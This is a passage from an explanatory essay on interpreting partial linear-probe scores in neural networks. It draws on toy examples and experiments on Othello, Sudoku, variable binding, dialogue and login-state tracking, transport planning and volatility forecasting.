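R² = (1/(2π))² / (1/2 × 1/12) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The table shows what a linear probe predicts in each case. The last row gives the score of the best possible nonlinear probe, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

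| True value | One bit | Value plus noise (average prediction) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| R², linear probe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| R², best possible probe | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1 |

The network that stores the value as an angle has the lowest linear score, even though it has lost no information about the value. Plotting the probe's predictions against the true values would distinguish the three networks. The plot would show two flat steps for the single bit, points scattered around a sloping line for the noisy value, and a smooth wave with no scatter for the angle. Repeating the same value in several prompts would also help, because only the noisy network's predictions would vary.

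A more flexible probe would raise the angle's score from 0.61 to 1 and leave the single bit's score unchanged. This flexibility let probes built from sine waves recover whole numbers that ordinary regression had missed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

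### Whose discs are they?

A probe can also score poorly because it predicts the wrong variable. The best-known case comes from the board game Othello, where two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. When they trained it on randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time.

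Li and colleagues fitted probes to a transformer's activations to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 percent error on an untrained copy of the transformer. A small neural network probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at its best layer, so they concluded that the transformer represents the board nonlinearly.

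The linear probes' accuracy of almost 80 percent probably reflects good detection of empty squares and little better than chance performance on disc color. About 53 percent of the squares in the data are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be wrong 23.5 percent of the time, close to the linear probes' 20.4 percent error rate at the best layer.

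In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same transformer but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. Linear probe accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 percent. Their probes also distinguished empty squares from occupied ones 98.9 percent of the time after the first layer's attention step, which supports the explanation for the earlier score.

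A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for the discs of the player to move and −1 for the opponent's discs. Let *t* be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then

color = *m* × *t*

where +1 means black. As with the products of features in Zhang and Li's networks, a linear probe can read both *m* and *t* and still fail to read the color. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, trained a similar network and found that a linear probe could tell whose turn it was more than 99 percent of the time. A neural network probe could therefore have read both values and multiplied them, which probably explains why it succeeded at predicting black and white.

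Steering supports the new labels. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations to change one disc's owner, then compared the transformer's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The transformer averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues used a more complicated method, repeatedly adjusting the activations until the nonlinear probe gave the desired reading, and it left an average of 0.12 errors.

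### A Sudoku grid without cells

A 2026 experiment found a similar mismatch in Sudoku, where every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. An eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step solutions solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. Linear probes on its activations at the end of the list of starting digits predicted which digit was in each filled cell.

At the best layer, the mean squared error was 0.032, for a target that is 1 if the cell contains the digit and 0 otherwise. If all digits are equally common, always predicting 1/9 gives an error of 0.099, so the probes' R² is about 0.68. When the experimenter instead asked whether each row, column or box contained a given digit, the probes made no mistakes.

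Probes could also perfectly separate the digits that were still allowed in an empty cell from those that weren't. This follows from the other result because a digit is allowed only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box, and a linear probe can check this by adding three yes-or-no values and requiring all three to be "absent". The same values don't determine what a filled cell contains. If row 7, column 4 and their shared box all contain a 2, it might be in the cell where the row and column meet, or the 2s might be in other cells. A probe that relied on these values would read cells well but imperfectly, which is what the experimenter found.

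The network's size may be one reason for this code. Each activation has 576 coordinates, which is enough to give each of the 243 combinations of digit with row, column or box a direction perpendicular to all the others, but not enough to do so for the 729 combinations of digit and cell. A solver also needs rows, columns and boxes to check moves.

In one example, 8 was the only digit allowed in a cell, and the model gave it a probability of almost 1. Subtracting the probe's direction for "row 2 contains an 8" made this probability tiny, and the model favored other digits in the same cell. The evidence that the model uses such directions comes from individual examples like this one, without a comparison to subtracting random directions.

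In both games, the useful test was to fit the same kind of probe to the same activations using a different description of the position. Because researchers can try many descriptions, a successful one needs to be checked on new data and tested with an intervention. Baldwin's steering also shows that directions may not be cleanly separated even when the labels are accurate. Adding the direction meant to flip the disc on square A1 also flipped the one on B2, according to the probe, and the network's predicted moves matched this unintended board.

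### Values left where they were written

Attention can fetch information from earlier tokens when it is needed, so a network doesn't have to gather all the information it uses into one activation. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, followed by a query. For example, after "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", a query for z should give 8. The other lines are distractors. The network answered more than 99.9 percent of new queries correctly.

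To find out whether the network kept a table of every variable's value, they fitted linear probes to the activation at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the right digit for 30.87 percent of the variables assigned so far and recovered the complete table 8.90 percent of the time. The second figure is even weaker than it looks, because the table has only one entry after the first line. A probe that succeeded there and failed after the other 15 lines would score 6.25 percent.

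Wu and colleagues located the missing values by patching. They changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original, one position at a time. In the example, the 8 moves from its own line to the "b" in "q = b", then to the "q" in "z = q", and finally to the query, mostly in layers 6 to 9. At these positions, they also swapped only the ten principal components that best predicted the digit. This changed the answer as intended in 92.17 percent of cases, and a similar swap for variable names succeeded in 87.08 percent.

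Because the query comes last, the activations on the assignment lines are the same whichever variable is queried. The network must therefore also pass digits along chains that turn out to be irrelevant, and only the final lookup can depend on the query. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the network tracks only the variables that matter for the answer. A better probe would test for each variable's digit on the line that assigns it.

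*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) makes this comparison in eight language models from four families. The models read conversations in which a user describes what they want, such as a restaurant in a certain area, and then write a database query. The researchers fitted probes to predict the exact value the user gave.

| Where the probe reads the value | Accuracy across the eight models (%) |
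|---|---|
| At the words where the user states it | 96.1 to 99.3 |
| Just before the model writes its query, three turns later | 18.2 to 31.3 |
| After the researchers add the name of the detail, such as "area" | 61.8 to 94.2 |

The last row shows that the model had not lost the value, despite the low score before the query. The value became much easier to read once the text named the detail. Blocking attention to the words in which the user stated the value cut the models' accuracy from 47.3–60.5 percent to 20.2–23.9 percent. Blocking other spans of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

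The same probing position also gave a misleading result when users changed their minds. Linear probes identified which of two values was current with only 51.0 to 59.1 percent accuracy, where chance is 50. Yet on the cases the probes got wrong, three of the larger models chose the current value 76 to 82 percent of the time. Dokme and Heck conclude that a weak probe doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Nonlinear probes did no better here, so a more flexible probe won't help if it reads from the wrong position.

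### Two failures or three?

Sometimes a network seems to store only a coarse version of a state. Probes on networks that track shuffled objects can recover the parity of a rearrangement before its exact order. Researchers can detect a coarse code by scoring the probe separately within each coarse class. A linear probe on the single-bit network, which stores only which half of the range a value falls in, has an R² of 0.75 overall, but its predictions are constant within the upper half and explain none of the variance there.

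Another 2026 experiment looked for such gaps in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a login page, where three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count. The text never includes the session's current state, which is one of six: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures.

A linear probe identified the state 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that used only the text. In some sessions, the same events in a different order would have led to a different state. No method that ignores order could exceed 60.4 percent on these sessions, but the probe reached 80.8 percent, so the activations carry information about order too.

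The probe could hardly distinguish "two failures" from "locked", which the average does not show. On order-dependent cases limited to these two, it was right 50.8 percent of the time. No layer did meaningfully better than chance, and stating the rules at the start of the prompt raised accuracy only to 56 percent.

The errors also depended on how long ago the last failure had happened. The probe correctly identified two failures 82 percent of the time immediately after the second one, but only 34 percent after two to four uneventful turns and 10 percent after five to eight. For locked accounts, accuracy rose from 59 to as much as 96 percent over similar delays. The experimenter took this to mean that the model becomes more certain that the account is locked. But a probe that can't read the count will rely on anything else that predicts the label. Locked accounts stay locked, so long uneventful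 stretches may be more common in locked sessions, and the probe could have learned that from its training data.

The experimenter trained two more probes on separate halves of the data to find out whether the errors came from the model or the original probe. If the model had stored a definite but wrong count, both new probes should have made the same mistake. They agreed on only 34 percent of the cases that the original probe got wrong. This is evidence that the model did not store a definite wrong count in a form that linear probes can read.

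Disagreement between two linear probes doesn't prove that the model stores no count, because they would also disagree if the count were stored as the product of other features or at earlier tokens. Agreement would be ambiguous too, because both probes could learn the same shortcut from the length of the delay. Asking the model whether another login attempt is allowed would help, since the correct answer is yes after two failures and no after three. The experimenter planned a behavioral test but didn't run it.

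### Room left in a transport plan

A partial score for a list of values may mean that the network stores some of them exactly and others not at all. If it stored the exact value of *x* in three quarters of prompts and nothing in the rest, R² would be 0.75.

In *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression*, Jaen Marquez, Chytas and Singh (2026) studied how to move goods from several sources to several targets at the lowest total cost. Each target needs a fixed amount. They trained a transformer that writes the plan one source at a time, so it has to respect the remaining capacity of each target:

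remaining capacity = required amount − amount sent by earlier sources

A ridge probe on the last layer recovered the remaining capacities of 30 targets with an R² of 0.71 on held-out plans. Jaen Marquez and colleagues take this as evidence that the model tracks these capacities.

The paper's description of the model lists the remaining capacities among its inputs. After each source, a calculation outside the network subtracts the amounts sent and passes the new capacities to the encoder, the part of the network that reads the problem. If this is correct, the model doesn't have to compute the capacities, and a regression on its input would score a perfect 1. The appendix on the probe instead refers to a written record of earlier sources, from which the model would have to add up the amounts itself. The probe result means something different in each case. The paper doesn't compare the probe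 with a regression on the input or a probe on an untrained network.

The probe became more accurate as the model wrote the amounts for one source, which the paper interprets as the model updating its record. But by the definition above, remaining capacity changes only between sources. More likely, the probed activations contained more of the relevant information as the model continued writing.

The paper also describes an intervention in which the researchers changed the record in 100 trials so that one target had no capacity left. The model sent less to that target in 99 trials, by an average of 87.3 percent, and sent nothing in 42. This is good evidence that capacity affects the plan. But if capacity is an input, the result shows only that the model uses its input. In either case, the intervention doesn't test the direction the probe found.

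Jaen Marquez and colleagues argue from the 57 partial reductions that the model tracks capacity as a continuous quantity. But the capacity was zero in every trial, so the correct amount was always zero and any partial reduction was a mistake. A test of their claim would set the capacity to several levels and check whether the amounts changed accordingly.

The model's plans are far more precise than the probe's readings. In a typical plan, the differences between the planned and required amounts, added up over all targets, come to about 0.1 percent of the total. With 30 targets of random size, the probe's R² of 0.71 implies a typical error per target of very roughly 1.5 percent of the total. The model must therefore have access to better values than those the probe reads from the last layer.

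Selective storage could explain the difference. An optimal plan for 30 sources and 30 targets needs at most 59 shipments, so only a few targets matter for each source. If the probed activations held 21 capacities exactly and no information about the other nine, the average R² would be 0.70. The decoder, which writes the plan, can also attend to the encoder's separate activation for each target, so it may retrieve a capacity only when needed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by reporting a score for each target, separating the likely destinations from the rest, and probing the encoder too.

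### When the output layer reads worse than the probe

A network may also store a quantity more accurately than its own output layer reads it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, tested this on simulated financial returns. Each return is random noise multiplied by the asset's current volatility, which measures the typical size of its price swings:

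return = exp(*h*/2) × *ε*

where *h* is the hidden log-volatility and *ε* is standard normal noise. A transformer with one layer received the last 21 returns of six assets and had to predict the next squared return of each. The researchers compared two estimates of *h* from the network's final activations, one from a ridge probe and one from the network's output layer.

| Training objective | Probe R² | Output layer R² |
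|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Replacing squared error with the Gaussian likelihood objective, which is designed for estimating variance, made a large difference to the output layer but a small one to the probe. This suggests that the loss of information under squared error occurs mostly when the output layer reads the activations. The probe has an advantage, however, because the researchers fitted it to the true volatility, which the network never received.

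Huang and Wang then replaced the output layer with the probe in networks trained on squared error. When volatility followed a 30-step cycle, the mean absolute error of the forecasts fell from 0.873 to 0.836. With a 365-step cycle, the setting in the table, it fell only from 0.856 to 0.853. The effect on mean squared error was mixed.

Squared returns are noisy and skewed, which helps explain why a better reading of volatility improved the forecasts so little. Even when *h* is known exactly, a squared return has a standard deviation 1.41 times its mean, so most of the forecast error is unavoidable. Mean absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which for a squared normal variable is only 45 percent of the mean. Exponentiating an estimate of *h* tends to give forecasts that are too low on average, because large values of *h* raise the mean disproportionately. The new output layer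 may therefore have reduced the absolute error partly by lowering the forecasts, which would also fit the mixed results for squared error.

The probe's R² of 0.88 should be compared with that of the best possible estimate from the same returns, because the inputs don't fully determine *h*. Even if an asset's volatility stayed constant, an estimate from 21 of its returns would typically be off by about 0.3 on the log scale, so no method can reach a perfect R². A probe that matched the best possible estimate would have recovered everything the inputs allow.

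### How much information a partial score guarantees

A probe's score on new data sets a lower limit on how much information the activations contain about the target. For a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, a standard result from information theory gives

information ≥ ½ log₂(0.703 / (1 − R²)) bits

An R² of 0.75 guarantees at least 0.75 bits. The single-bit network holds exactly 1 bit and the network with the noisy value holds about 0.97 bits, so this lower bound is fairly close for both. For the network that stores an angle, the score of 0.61 guarantees only 0.42 bits, although the activation determines *x* exactly. The score alone doesn't show how far the true amount is above the bound.

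The network may not have computed the target at all, since a probe can recover parts of any variable even from a random layer, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) points out. In Baldwin's work on Othello, one network trained on games in which each player favored moves toward a particular corner, and another trained on games without such preferences. A probe identified the favored corner 99 percent of the time in the first network, but also 93 percent of the time in the second. The probe can mostly infer the corner from the positions of the discs, so only the six-point difference suggests that the first network learned about preferences at all.

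A partial score also doesn't measure how much of an algorithm a network has learned. The variable-binding network answers almost every query correctly, although probes recover less than a third of the variables' values. R² measures the share of the variance in one chosen quantity that a probe explains, so an R² of 0.71 for remaining capacities doesn't mean that the transport model has learned 71 percent of a method for solving transport problems. A calculation can depend entirely on a distinction that accounts for little of that variance, such as whether a login attempt was the second failure or the third.

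The claim that a network uses an approximate algorithm needs evidence from the network's errors, since a partial probe score does not prove it. Suppose the network with the noisy value is tested on whether *x* is above 0.5. When *x* is 0.6, the noise pushes the stored value below 0.5 in about 27 percent of prompts. If the network relies on that value, it should answer incorrectly on those prompts, which should be the same ones where the probe's reading falls below 0.5. The single-bit network would always answer this question correctly but would perform at chance on whether 0.6 or 0.9 was larger. The network that stores an angle could answer both questions without error, even though its probe score is the lowest of the three.
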